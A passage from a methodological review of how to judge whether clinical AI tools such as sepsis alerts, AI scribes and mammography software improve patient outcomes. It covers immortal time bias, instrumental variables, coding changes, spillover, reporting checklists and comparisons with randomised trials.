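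Evidence that does not depend on weighting provides better support. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers, about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, after accepting a safety-net alert on an examination they had first considered unsuspicious. Eisemann and colleagues believe that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Even so, a real increase in detection is likely, and a randomised Swedish trial of a different AI workflow also found an increase. It is less clear how much women benefit, because 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous.

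### Sepsis alerts confirmed within three hours

Selection is harder to remove with a sepsis alert, because the decision to respond is a judgement about the patient. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, asks clinicians to evaluate a patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use at five hospitals, in a dataset of more than 590,000 patient encounters according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

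After adjustment for patients' presentation and severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures correspond to death rates of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

Staff may confirm alerts faster in easier cases. A patient with a fever, low blood pressure and an infected wound is easy to recognise and has a standard treatment. A confused patient with no fever may be hard to diagnose and may die of something that antibiotics cannot treat. Prompt confirmation may also be more common on well-staffed shifts, when nurses have time to open the alert and do everything else sooner. But the bias could also make prompt confirmation look less beneficial than it is, because staff often respond fastest to the patients who look most ill.

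Adams and colleagues answered part of this objection. They excluded patients who had already received antibiotics, which removed many whom doctors had recognised without the alert, and they adjusted for recorded differences in how ill patients were. All the patients came from the period after the launch, so a long-term fall in sepsis deaths could not create the difference on its own. They described their result as an association. Recorded severity is still an imperfect measure of how puzzling a patient looked or how stretched the ward was, and *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, notes that confounding may remain because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

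Later articles have often dropped this caution. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* presents the difference as a reduction in deaths when clinicians acted on alerts, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed lower mortality. Even without confounding, the comparison would not measure the effect of installing TREWS, because patients in both groups triggered alerts. If doctors would have recognised the promptly confirmed cases just as quickly without the software, installing it would have saved none of those patients.

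### Writing down the trial first

Target trial emulation, an approach Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, can clarify what a comparison of care with and without the tool measures. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then follows it as closely as the records allow. The protocol must state who is eligible, which courses of action it compares and when follow-up starts. Patients must become eligible, join a group and start follow-up at the same moment, and the analyst may use only information available by then to decide who is eligible.

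This rule prevents an error called immortal time bias. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in the morning, and doctors open an AI tool, if at all, on the evening round. The tool has no effect. Twenty patients die before the round. Doctors then open the tool for half of the remaining 980, and 10% of both halves die later. The analyst sees:

- Tool used: 49 deaths among 490 patients, or 10.0%.
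- Tool not used: 49 + 20 = 69 deaths among 510 patients, or 13.5%.

The tool appears to reduce mortality by 3.5 percentage points. The hours before the round are "immortal" for the first group, because anyone who died during them could only be counted in the second group.

The simplest remedy is to start follow-up at the evening round, which gives a death rate of 10% in both groups. If doctors open the tool at many different times, the analyst can instead enter two copies of every patient at admission, one for each course of action. A copy leaves the analysis when the patient's care no longer matches its assigned course, and the analyst gives more weight to similar copies that remain. The 20 early deaths then count in both groups, so each group has 118 deaths per 1,000 patients.

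Unless follow-up starts three hours after the alert, a comparison like the TREWS one has the same weakness, because a patient who dies before anyone responds is counted in the unconfirmed group. Such deaths are probably too rare to explain a 3.3-point difference. Eligibility is a bigger concern. A trial would enrol everyone who triggered an alert, because nobody knows for certain at that point which patients have sepsis.

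The choice of comparison group matters most. A hospital considering TREWS would want to compare patient outcomes with visible and hidden alerts, and statistical adjustment cannot provide that comparison when every alert was visible.

### Instruments that shift use of the tool

Target trial emulation prevents timing errors, but clinicians still chose when to use the tool. An instrumental variable shifts use of the tool, affects the outcome only through that use, and is unrelated to confounders such as severity. Analysts group patients by the instrument rather than by whether the clinician chose to use the tool. To estimate the effect of use, they divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use, as in a fuzzy discontinuity design.

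Cancer screening is a well-developed example. NordICC, a large trial, randomly invited some people to a colonoscopy, but many did not attend. People who attend may be healthier than those who don't, so *Effect of colonoscopy screening on risks of colorectal cancer and related death* (2025) used the invitation as an instrument for the colonoscopy. This method does not require data on confounders. Angrist and Hull (2023) applied it to five trials in *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention to screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials* and found a stable reduction in colorectal cancer.

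Completed studies of this kind are very hard to find for clinical AI. Most researchers with a plausible instrument estimate the effect of having access to the tool, but not the effect of using it.

In an encouragement design, a hospital could send reminders about a sepsis alert to a random half of its doctors. Those doctors would probably use the alert more, but the reminders might also make them watch more closely for sepsis when the alert has not fired. Sending the other doctors general reminders about sepsis that do not mention the alert would reduce this problem.

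The Veterans Health Administration staged access to colonoscopy AI by supplying it to 42 randomly selected facilities, with another 97 as controls. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points.

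The 4.9-point increase in adenoma detection is the effect of having access to the tool. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which procedures used the AI, but about three-quarters of surveyed endoscopists said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures. If endoscopists used it in 80% of all procedures, the effect of using it would be 4.9/0.8, or about 6 points, assuming that access affected detection only through use. That assumption may not hold, because endoscopists who know that managers are evaluating a new device may search more carefully even when it is off.

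Without randomisation, staged access can still help if the order in which clinicians receive licences is unrelated to their workload or skill. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied note-writing software in a US health network that did not tell physicians in advance when they would receive access. Access raised monthly output by about 35 work relative value units (the billing points that US health systems use to measure physicians' work), or 21% of the earlier average. About 60% of eligible physicians used the software over the first year, so the effect among those users would be about 58 units if access affected output only through use of the software.

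Managers may add appointments to the schedule of everyone who gets a licence, including physicians who never use it. The software may also have raised measured output by leading to fuller billing for the same care. Physicians held five or six more appointments a month, which at typical values for an office visit would account for at most about half of the 35 units. Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher billing codes reflect care that physicians really delivered, but correcting earlier underbilling would raise measured output without any extra work.

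Emergency patients usually cannot choose who reads their scan. If some radiologists follow AI advice much more than others, patients who arrive during those radiologists' shifts get more AI-influenced care by chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found wide variation of this kind among 389 radiologists in 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

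Radiologists who follow the AI may also be better or worse at reading the rest of the scan, which would affect patients even without the AI. Comparing each radiologist's results before and after the tool arrived can reduce this problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to combine the staggered roll-out with the near-random assignment of patients, and have collected 60 patient and scan characteristics to check how random the assignment is. Their January 2026 paper describes how radiologists used the AI but does not yet estimate its causal effect.

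The ratio can also be misleading, as in a fuzzy discontinuity design, if the instrument shifts some patients' care in the opposite direction from others'. This can happen when one radiologist trusts the AI on large clots and another trusts it on small ones.

Patients who arrive during an unplanned outage should resemble those who arrive just before or after it, because the outage doesn't affect when people get ill. Planned gaps in availability are less useful for comparison. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes fracture-detection software that ran only at night and on weekends for its first year. The software found fractures in 31.2% of radiographs during that year and in 23.3% after it began running at all hours. Patients who come in at night are evidently different, and fewer staff are available to treat them.

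Even an unplanned outage can affect patients by disabling other systems. HIStalk describes a Mayo Clinic study of operating-room downtime in which any of seven core systems could have failed, including those for ordering and viewing images. If a sepsis alert fails along with the ordering system, antibiotics may arrive late because nobody can order them electronically. The analyst would then credit the alert with the ordering system's benefits.

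A fault in a single alert gives a cleaner comparison. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* describes an alert that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The alert stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. Staff who do not know about such a fault cannot compensate for it and may still rely on the alert, so losing it could do more harm than never having had it.

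Short outages also affect very few patients. At a hospital with ten alerts a day, a six-hour failure would suppress two or three. A useful study would need hundreds of such outages, or a fault that went unnoticed for months. It would also need a log showing when each failure began and which patients should have triggered an alert.

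## Problems that every design shares, and the records that reveal them

A log of outages shows when a sepsis alert was off, but not how many patients had sepsis at the time. If staff record fewer diagnoses when no alert prompts them, an analyst who relies on recorded cases will compare two differently defined groups of patients. This problem can also occur in randomised trials, and a better comparison group does not solve it, because the tool changes the data.

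### Tools that change the records

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases a year and 100 of these patients die, a death rate of 10%. It then installs an alert that leads doctors to record another 250 mild cases a year, none of them fatal. The death rate falls to 100 in 1,250, or 8%, although the alert has saved nobody. If a similar hospital without the alert stays at 10%, a difference-in-differences analysis will find a false benefit of 2 percentage points.

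A change in coding rules had a similar effect across England. In April 2017 the national data agency, NHS Digital, told hospitals to list sepsis as the main diagnosis more often, for example when a patient had both pneumonia and sepsis. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* (Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues, 2022) found that admissions with recorded sepsis rose from 199,395 in the year before the change to 312,780 in the year after. Among admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis, the death rate fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, and to 15.7% a year later.

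Around the same time, NHS England announced "Hundreds of lives saved through new tech to spot sepsis". After allowing for the national shift, Atkin and colleagues found no hospital with significantly lower sepsis mortality than expected. Some alerts may still have saved lives, but recorded death rates from those years are poor evidence that they did.

Alerts can also change the records directly, because many automatically enter a sepsis code when a clinician responds. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied three English hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools in 2016 and 2017, two digital and one on paper. Recorded sepsis rose when a tool was introduced. The number of deaths among patients with recorded sepsis also rose, but the proportion who died fell.

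Honeyford and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on a much broader set of patients, those with any bacterial infection serious enough to need admission. After adjustment for earlier trends and patients' characteristics, the odds of death fell significantly in only one hospital group, by 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). That group launched its alert in April 2017, the same month as the national coding change. The broader definition should help, because a patient whose main diagnosis changes from pneumonia to sepsis stays in the analysis. But it may not be enough, because the odds of death also appeared to rise by 27% in a fourth hospital group that introduced only an electronic record system, and the researchers attribute that rise to coding.

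The safest check is to use a denominator that the tool cannot alter, such as all emergency admissions. If the hospital in the example has 20,000 emergency admissions and 400 deaths a year, the death rate is 2% before and after the alert, which correctly shows no benefit. This check is less precise, however. An alert that saved 20 lives a year would lower the rate only to 1.9%, and detecting that fall would take about 300,000 admissions in each period.

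Clinical measurements offer a compromise. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) studied patients with suspected infection and organ failure at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Mortality fell from 17.9% to 14.7% among patients whose diagnosis codes recorded organ failure, but hardly changed, from 14.1% to 13.8%, among those whose laboratory results or treatments showed it. The hospitals had begun to use the codes for milder illness. For example, the average rise in creatinine among patients coded for kidney failure fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per decilitre.

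Rhee and colleagues counted anyone with an order for a blood culture as having a suspected infection. That definition would not work for evaluating an alert that prompts doctors to order cultures. Vital signs and blood tests taken on arrival, before the alert can affect care, would define the group more reliably.

Adjusting for other illnesses can make the problem worse. Among patients in England whose main diagnosis was sepsis, the median predicted risk of death, calculated from the recorded conditions, rose from about 9.9% to 10.9% after the coding change, while the actual death rate fell. An analysis that compares actual deaths with predicted deaths would therefore find a larger improvement than one that uses the death rate alone.

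Note-writing software could create the same illusion. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (*Policy brief*, 2025) cite a Texas cancer practice where the software increased documented diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They note that the extra diagnoses may be real ones that busy doctors used to leave out. Suppose a risk model predicts that 10 of 100 patients will return to hospital, and 10 do. If the software adds diagnoses, the model might predict 12 returns for the same patients. When 10 still return, the clinic appears to have prevented two. Analysts can avoid this by adjusting only for conditions recorded before the software arrived.

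Doctors can also record fewer diagnoses. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, doctors entered a depression code at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one in the same period. Antidepressant prescriptions differed less (5% and 6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Prescriptions are therefore a useful check on whether a change in recorded diagnoses reflects a change in patients.

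Treatment records have played a similar part in a dispute over US hospital bills. According to HFMA's *Fast Finance*, a study by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, examined a code for anaemia after heavy bleeding in childbirth. Between 2022 and 2025, use of the code rose from 4% to 12.3% of maternity admissions at "high-growth" hospitals and from 7.9% to 8.2% at "low-growth" ones, but transfusions stayed fairly flat. The association suggests in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* that AI is driving such increases. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated. Flat transfusion rates suggest that patients did not become much sicker, but they cannot show whether AI caused the increase in coding. The high-growth hospitals also started at about half the others' rate, so part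 of the rise may have come from coding cases they had previously missed.

Appointment records can be used to check whether workload changed. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found that physicians in San Francisco who adopted AI scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than colleagues who did not, after allowing for earlier differences. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected more care or fuller coding. But adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which would explain most of the increase if an average visit is worth about two units.

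### Spillover between patients

An alert can affect patients who never trigger it. This spillover is a form of interference, but unlike the interference caused by retraining a model, it works through the staff. Suppose that 30% of patients on either side of an alert threshold would die if the ward had no alert, and that the alert lowers the rate to 24% among those who trigger it:

| What happens to patients just below the threshold | Their death rate | Apparent effect of the alert, percentage points |
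|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | −6 |
| Staff apply what the alerts have taught them | 28% | −4 |
| Staff leave them to attend to alerted patients | 32% | −8 |

If staff apply what they learn from the alerts to other patients, comparing alerted patients with the others understates the benefit to alerted patients and leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Alerts can also draw staff away from other patients, and the resulting harm to those patients makes the alerts look more beneficial than they are.

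An alert at one hospital can also affect patients at the hospitals it is compared with. Doctors who rotate through several hospitals can carry habits learned from the alert to hospitals that do not have it, which shrinks the estimated effect. If alerted patients fill a regional intensive care unit, patients from other hospitals may have to wait for a bed, which inflates the estimate. A before-and-after study of every patient on the ward would include all their gains and losses, but it could not separate these from other changes over time.

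A small increase in risk for many patients can cancel a large benefit to a few. On the hypothetical ward, the alert saves six of the 100 patients who trigger it. If deaths among the other 900 rise from 18 to 24 because nurses have less time for them, the alert prevents no deaths overall. An analyst would need about 8,000 unalerted patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in their death rate, from 2.0% to 2.7%.

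Hospitals should therefore track outcomes among patients who never trigger an alert. At Kaiser, these patients' adjusted risk of death hardly changed with the programme, so the alerts are unlikely to have harmed them much. A fall in their death rate would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect spillover or a general improvement in care.

Staff records can help show whether alerts are diverting staff from unalerted patients or teaching staff something that also helps those patients. If unalerted patients wait longer for a review on days with many alerts, the alerts are probably diverting staff. If unalerted patients do better only when their nurse has already worked with the alert, learning is a more likely explanation than a hospital-wide trend.

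### Bundled changes

When an alert is introduced with staff training, a new protocol or extra nurses, as at Kaiser, a study estimates the effect of the whole package. In *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, Casula, Caskey and colleagues (2016) describe a trial at five UK hospitals that combined electronic detection of acute kidney injury with staff education. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* reports that a stepped-wedge trial in this field improved recognition of kidney injury and shortened hospital stays, but did not reduce deaths within 30 days. Randomising the launch order protects such a comparison from many other changes, but it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the teaching.

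An uncontrolled launch has both problems. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* compared 1,613 patients with kidney injury before the alert's launch with 1,561 after it, and found lower 30-day mortality in the later group. The hospital had introduced the alert together with a set of recommended treatments and an education programme, so the difference can't be attributed to the alert alone.

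An estimate for the package is still useful to a hospital that plans to copy all of it. To measure what the software adds, managers can introduce the parts at different times. Suppose mortality is 12% at first, 11% after training and 10% once trained staff also have the alert. If nothing else changed, the package lowered mortality by 2 percentage points, and the alert contributed 1 of them. To find out how well the alert would work with untrained staff, managers would also have to give it to some wards without the training.

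Analysts can separate these changes only if someone recorded them. A hospital needs dated records of new protocols, training sessions and attendance, and the number of staff on each shift. Staffing figures matter even when nobody planned a change, because managers may add staff to the night shift after a run of bad results.

### Versions that nobody recorded

A study of an alert may cover several different interventions without the analyst knowing it. Suppose an alert appears as a pop-up for six months and lowers mortality among alerted patients by 6 percentage points. The vendor then replaces the pop-up with a small banner, which staff ignore, and the benefit disappears. If equal numbers of patients trigger the alert in each half of the year, a study of the full year will estimate a benefit of 3 points. A reader would conclude that the alert helps a little and would not learn that only the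 pop-up worked.

Safety measures can have the same effect. Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that becomes less accurate for patients aged 70 or over, so the hospital turns off alerts for them while engineers recalibrate it. If nobody logs the pause, an analyst will count older patients with high scores as alerted even though their clinicians saw no alert. The alert will then appear less effective than it is, or appear not to work in older people.

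Fosset and colleagues recommend that hospitals archive each version of a model with its release notes, its settings and a snapshot of its training data. An evaluation also needs a record for every score, including:

- the time, the model version and the threshold in force;
- whether the software displayed an alert, in what form and to whom;
- when someone opened it and what they did next.

Details like these also help readers judge whether a result applies to their own hospital. In the English study, two hospital groups used different interventions that both count as "digital sepsis alerts". One had adapted published sepsis criteria locally, and the other used an algorithm supplied with its record system.

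### How many ways to analyse the data

Even with perfect records, the analyst has many choices to make. Suppose an alert has no effect and a team tries three study periods, three bandwidths and four outcomes, which makes 36 analyses. Each analysis has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. If the analyses were independent, the team would have a 60% chance of finding at least one such benefit. The real chance is lower because the analyses share much of their data, but it is still well above 2.5%.

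The choice of statistical model can matter just as much. In the English sepsis study, all three hospital groups with a screening tool had significantly lower mortality in the simplest analysis. Only two did after adjustment for earlier trends, and only one did after further adjustment for patients' characteristics. Honeyford and colleagues published all of these results. If they had published only the first, readers could not have seen how much the findings depend on the model.

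The same study shows why a plan should specify the expected direction of an effect. The researchers planned to test whether the tools worked differently at different ages, and cited evidence that fast treatment may matter more for younger patients. They found a benefit among older patients in the two hospital groups with no significant overall effect, and no difference by age in the third. The pattern could be real, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction.

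Selective publication adds to the problem, since a hospital that finds no benefit may never write up its results. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, used Egger's test to check whether small studies reported systematically different results from large ones. It found a difference for the time to antibiotics and the proportion of patients who had a lactate test (p = 0.01 for each), but not for mortality (p = 0.53). The test has little power when there are few studies, so the mortality result is only weak evidence against selective publication. Small studies may also differ for other reasons, for example because small departments follow alerts more closely.

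### What to arrange before launch

A hospital can prepare for most of these problems before clinicians start using the tool. McCradden and colleagues say that hospitals underuse silent trials and could also use them to assess fairness among local patients. Analysts can use data from a silent trial to choose a bandwidth, test their code and run placebo tests, then commit to a method before they see any results from the live tool.

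The team should register this plan publicly. The plan should name the main outcome, the patients in the denominator, the study period and the rule for choosing the bandwidth, and explain how the analysis will handle a new version or threshold. Registration is less convincing when the outcome data already exist, because nobody can prove that the analysts had not looked at them. A hospital can reduce this doubt by releasing the outcomes to the analysts only after registration.

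Researchers can also use a preparatory phase to define what counts as using the tool. Before the Wisconsin trial of note-writing software began, Afshar and colleagues measured use among 20 clinicians over 8,527 visits. They set the minimum acceptable level of use at 48%, three standard deviations below the average, and used it to guide how licences were allocated. Setting the level in advance prevents analysts from choosing whichever definition of a user gives the best result. If clinicians lose their licences for low use, analysts should still count them in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

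The plan should also name negative-control outcomes, which the tool cannot affect but which would reveal a particular bias. The Welsh kidney study used new cancer diagnoses as its negative control. The choice of outcome depends on the suspected bias. In a study of sepsis alerts, a fall in deaths from stomach bleeding could reveal better staffing, while a rise in recorded cases of diabetes could reveal a campaign for fuller documentation.

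A negative control must be estimated precisely enough to detect the bias. Honeyford and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in deaths among patients with bleeding from the upper digestive tract. This supports the fall they found among patients with infections only if the confidence interval for the bleeding patients excludes a fall that large.

### Reporting guidelines and risk-of-bias tools

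Several checklists ask authors to report this information, but most of those written for AI are not meant for quasi-experiments. Fosset and colleagues summarise the AI guidelines in the lower half of this table:

| Tool | What it covers |
|---|---|
| STROBE | Reports of observational studies |
| RECORD | Extra items for studies of routine health data, including the codes that define patients and outcomes |
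| TARGET | Reports of observational studies that emulate a target trial |
| ROBINS-I | Risk of bias in non-randomised studies of interventions |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Protocols and reports of clinical trials of AI, including model versions and updates |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical evaluation, including workflow and how clinicians use the tool |
| TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI | Reporting and risk of bias for prediction models |
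| STARD-AI | Reports of diagnostic accuracy |

PROBAST+AI assesses prediction studies, so a deterioration model can do well on it even if its alerts help nobody. For a quasi-experiment, STROBE and RECORD are a better starting point, and authors can add CONSORT-AI's items on versions and updates. TARGET, published in 2025, suits comparisons of users with non-users better than it suits a discontinuity at a threshold.

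Reporting guidelines make a study's weaknesses easier to see but don't remove them. Holmgren and colleagues followed the STROBE guideline but still could not tell whether patients received more care or the same care was coded more fully.

Reviewers using ROBINS-I judge bias in seven areas: confounding, selection of patients, classification of the intervention, departures from the intended intervention, missing data, measurement of outcomes and selection of the reported result. Changes in recording belong under measurement of outcomes, and unlogged versions of the AI belong under classification of the intervention. Spillover has no area of its own, so reviewers have to remember to look for it.

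The ratings also depend on how strictly reviewers apply ROBINS-I. A "low" risk of bias means that a study is comparable to a well-run randomised trial. The 2024 meta-analysis of sepsis alerts rated 16 of its 22 studies as low risk, four as moderate and two as serious. So many low ratings seem too generous for a field in which new alerts often come with training, new protocols and changes in how staff record sepsis.

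## Do these designs give the same answers as randomised trials?

In a within-study comparison, researchers measure the error in a quasi-experiment by comparing it with a randomised trial of the same intervention. They replace the randomised control group of a completed trial with a comparison group built by a non-randomised method, estimate the effect again and subtract the trial's estimate.

Suppose a trial displays a deterioration alert for half of the patients who reach the threshold and hides it for the other half. Of the patients whose alerts staff can see, 24% die, against 30% of those with hidden alerts. A second analyst never sees the hidden-alert patients and uses similar patients at a neighbouring hospital instead. After adjustment for severity, 28% of them die. The second analyst's error is

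(24 − 28) − (24 − 30) = 30 − 28 = 2 percentage points

The alerted patients appear in both estimates, so their death rate cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The error depends only on how closely the death rate of the neighbouring hospital's patients matches the rate the alerted patients would have had without the alerts.

Subtracting one estimate from the other makes sense only if both have the same estimand. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, therefore also require the same treated group and the same outcome. Waddington and colleagues contrast this with cross-study comparisons, which are indirect because the patients, the intervention and the comparator may all differ between studies.

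One within-study comparison rarely shows whether a design gives the same answer as a randomised trial. If 850 patients had hidden alerts and 850 came from the neighbouring hospital, chance alone could produce an apparent error of up to about 4.4 points in either direction. That is most of the alert's 6-point effect, so researchers have to pool many comparisons.

### Small average errors and large single ones

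On average, regression discontinuity designs give nearly the same answers as randomised trials. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) pooled 15 within-study comparisons. Each compared a regression discontinuity estimate with a trial's estimate at the same threshold, so differences between people near the threshold and people far from it could not explain any gap. The average error was below 0.01 standard deviations of the outcome.

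Chaplin and colleagues also used "shrunken" estimates, which pull each study's error towards the average of all 15. After shrinkage, every discontinuity estimate was within 0.07 standard deviations of its trial's result. The unshrunken errors varied more, especially in small samples and in analyses that assumed a fixed formula for how the outcome changes with the score. This wider spread is the relevant one for a hospital with a single study of its own alert. In an interview about the paper, Chaplin advised caution with samples below 1,100. The Stanford estimate is based on 963 patients near the threshold. Chaplin also said that the evidence does not mean the design is as good as a trial when both are possible.

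The 15 comparisons may also overstate the design's accuracy. Researchers who know their estimate will be compared with a trial's have less freedom to pick the bandwidth that gives the result they hoped for, as Chaplin pointed out. Such a review also includes only studies in which treatment changed enough at the threshold for the design to work. Chaplin had twice tried to use the design in earlier projects, and both attempts failed because treatment hardly changed at the threshold.

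For other designs, the errors can be much larger. Zurovac and colleagues examined 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them about school achievement and only two about health. They recorded whether each non-randomised analysis had an earlier measurement of the outcome, a comparison group from the same local area, and a fairly rich set of other characteristics. These are the errors in single estimates, in standard deviations:

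| What the analysis had | Average error | Spread of errors | Smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.48 | 0.75 | −2.65 to 0.41 |
| Earlier measurement only | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.53 to 0.81 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

With an earlier measurement alone, the average error was almost zero because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but one estimate was wrong by 0.81 standard deviations. Some of the spread in errors is due to chance. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because each comes from different studies.

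Zurovac and colleagues also estimated the probability that a future analysis with all three features would be within 0.10 standard deviations of a trial's result. Under their more cautious model, the probability was 59% for a single estimate and 83% for a whole study's average. Under their other model, it was 86% and 100%.

The nearest equivalent for clinical AI is a difference-in-differences study that compares hospitals in one health system and has good data on severity of illness. Most education studies, however, also have each pupil's test score from before the programme. A study of deaths has no such earlier measurement for each patient, so it has to use the hospital's earlier death rate instead.

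An error of 0.10 standard deviations sounds trivial, and in education it is roughly the distance from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. It can matter a great deal for mortality. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome that happens to a proportion p of patients is

√(p(1 − p))

When 30% of patients die, the standard deviation of mortality is 0.46, so 0.10 standard deviations is 4.6 percentage points. The San Diego sepsis alert's estimated benefit of 1.9 points, against a forecast mortality of 11.4%, is only 0.06 standard deviations. An error of 0.10 standard deviations, which education researchers would ignore, could therefore account for the entire estimated benefit.

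### What the Cochrane review adds

There is much more evidence on ordinary observational studies in health, although most of it comes from cross-study comparisons. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, pooled 34 earlier reviews covering 2,138 randomised trials and 2,785 observational studies. For each earlier review, it divided the relative effect in the trials by the relative effect in the observational studies. The average ratio was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). If observational studies find that a treatment multiplies the odds of death by 0.80, a ratio of 1.08 means trials find about 0.86, a slightly smaller benefit.

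Here too, individual reviews disagree more than the average suggests. A ratio of 0.70 in one review and 1.43 in another average out to perfect agreement. Toews and colleagues could compare the direction of effect in 28 reviews, and in 10 of them the trials and the observational studies probably pointed in opposite directions. All 28 pairs of confidence intervals overlapped, but wide intervals overlap easily. A more useful figure for a hospital is that the trials confirmed, with a significant result of their own, only 5 of the 10 statistically significant effects found in observational studies.

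Seven of the reviews covered observational studies that used propensity scores, and their average ratio was 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17). For studies without propensity scores, it was 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11). The intervals overlap too much to show that the adjustment brought the ratio closer to 1.

Toews and colleagues rated the evidence as low certainty. It comes from cohort, case-control and cross-sectional studies, so it applies most directly to comparisons between clinicians who use a tool and those who do not, and very little to designs based on alert thresholds or staggered launches.

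### Mammography in Sweden and Germany

The two best-matched large studies of clinical AI are in breast screening. The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each examination, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and highlighted suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

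Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, while those working without it found 262 among 52,872. These are rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers does not by itself help women, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

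| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate.

The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93), while radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some were probably cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and others may have been harmless.

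In Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI, Eisemann and colleagues estimated a 17.6% increase in detection after weighting. The Swedish trial's detection ratio is about 1.10 times the German one, with an interval from roughly 0.90 to 1.33, so chance could explain the gap. Before weighting, the German increase was about 8%, just below the trial's confidence interval. Weighting moved the estimate towards the trial's, which is mildly encouraging.

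It is not a test of bias, because the two studies differ in almost everything except the comparator:

- German women were aged 50 to 69, while a quarter of the Swedish women were under 47.
- German radiologists recalled about 38 in every 1,000 women without AI, roughly twice the Swedish rate.
- German examinations always had two readers, and in 59% of the AI group only one of them used the AI.
- The Swedish report names a single version of its software. The German product went through ten updates, three of which changed the AI models.

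An error that exaggerated the German benefit could hide behind a weaker use of the AI, and the two results would still agree.

Other studies help show which findings hold under different designs. A review of over-detection in breast screening reports results from Denmark's programme before and after it introduced AI. The Institut National du Cancer (2026), the French cancer agency, summarises a trial that compared standard reading with an AI strategy in which the software alone read the lowest-risk examinations.

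| Study | Comparison | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | Randomised | +29% | +8% |
| Trial with partly automated reading | Paired | +15% | +15% |
| German study | Radiologists' choice, weighted | +18% | −3% |
| Danish programme | Before and after | +17% | −21% |

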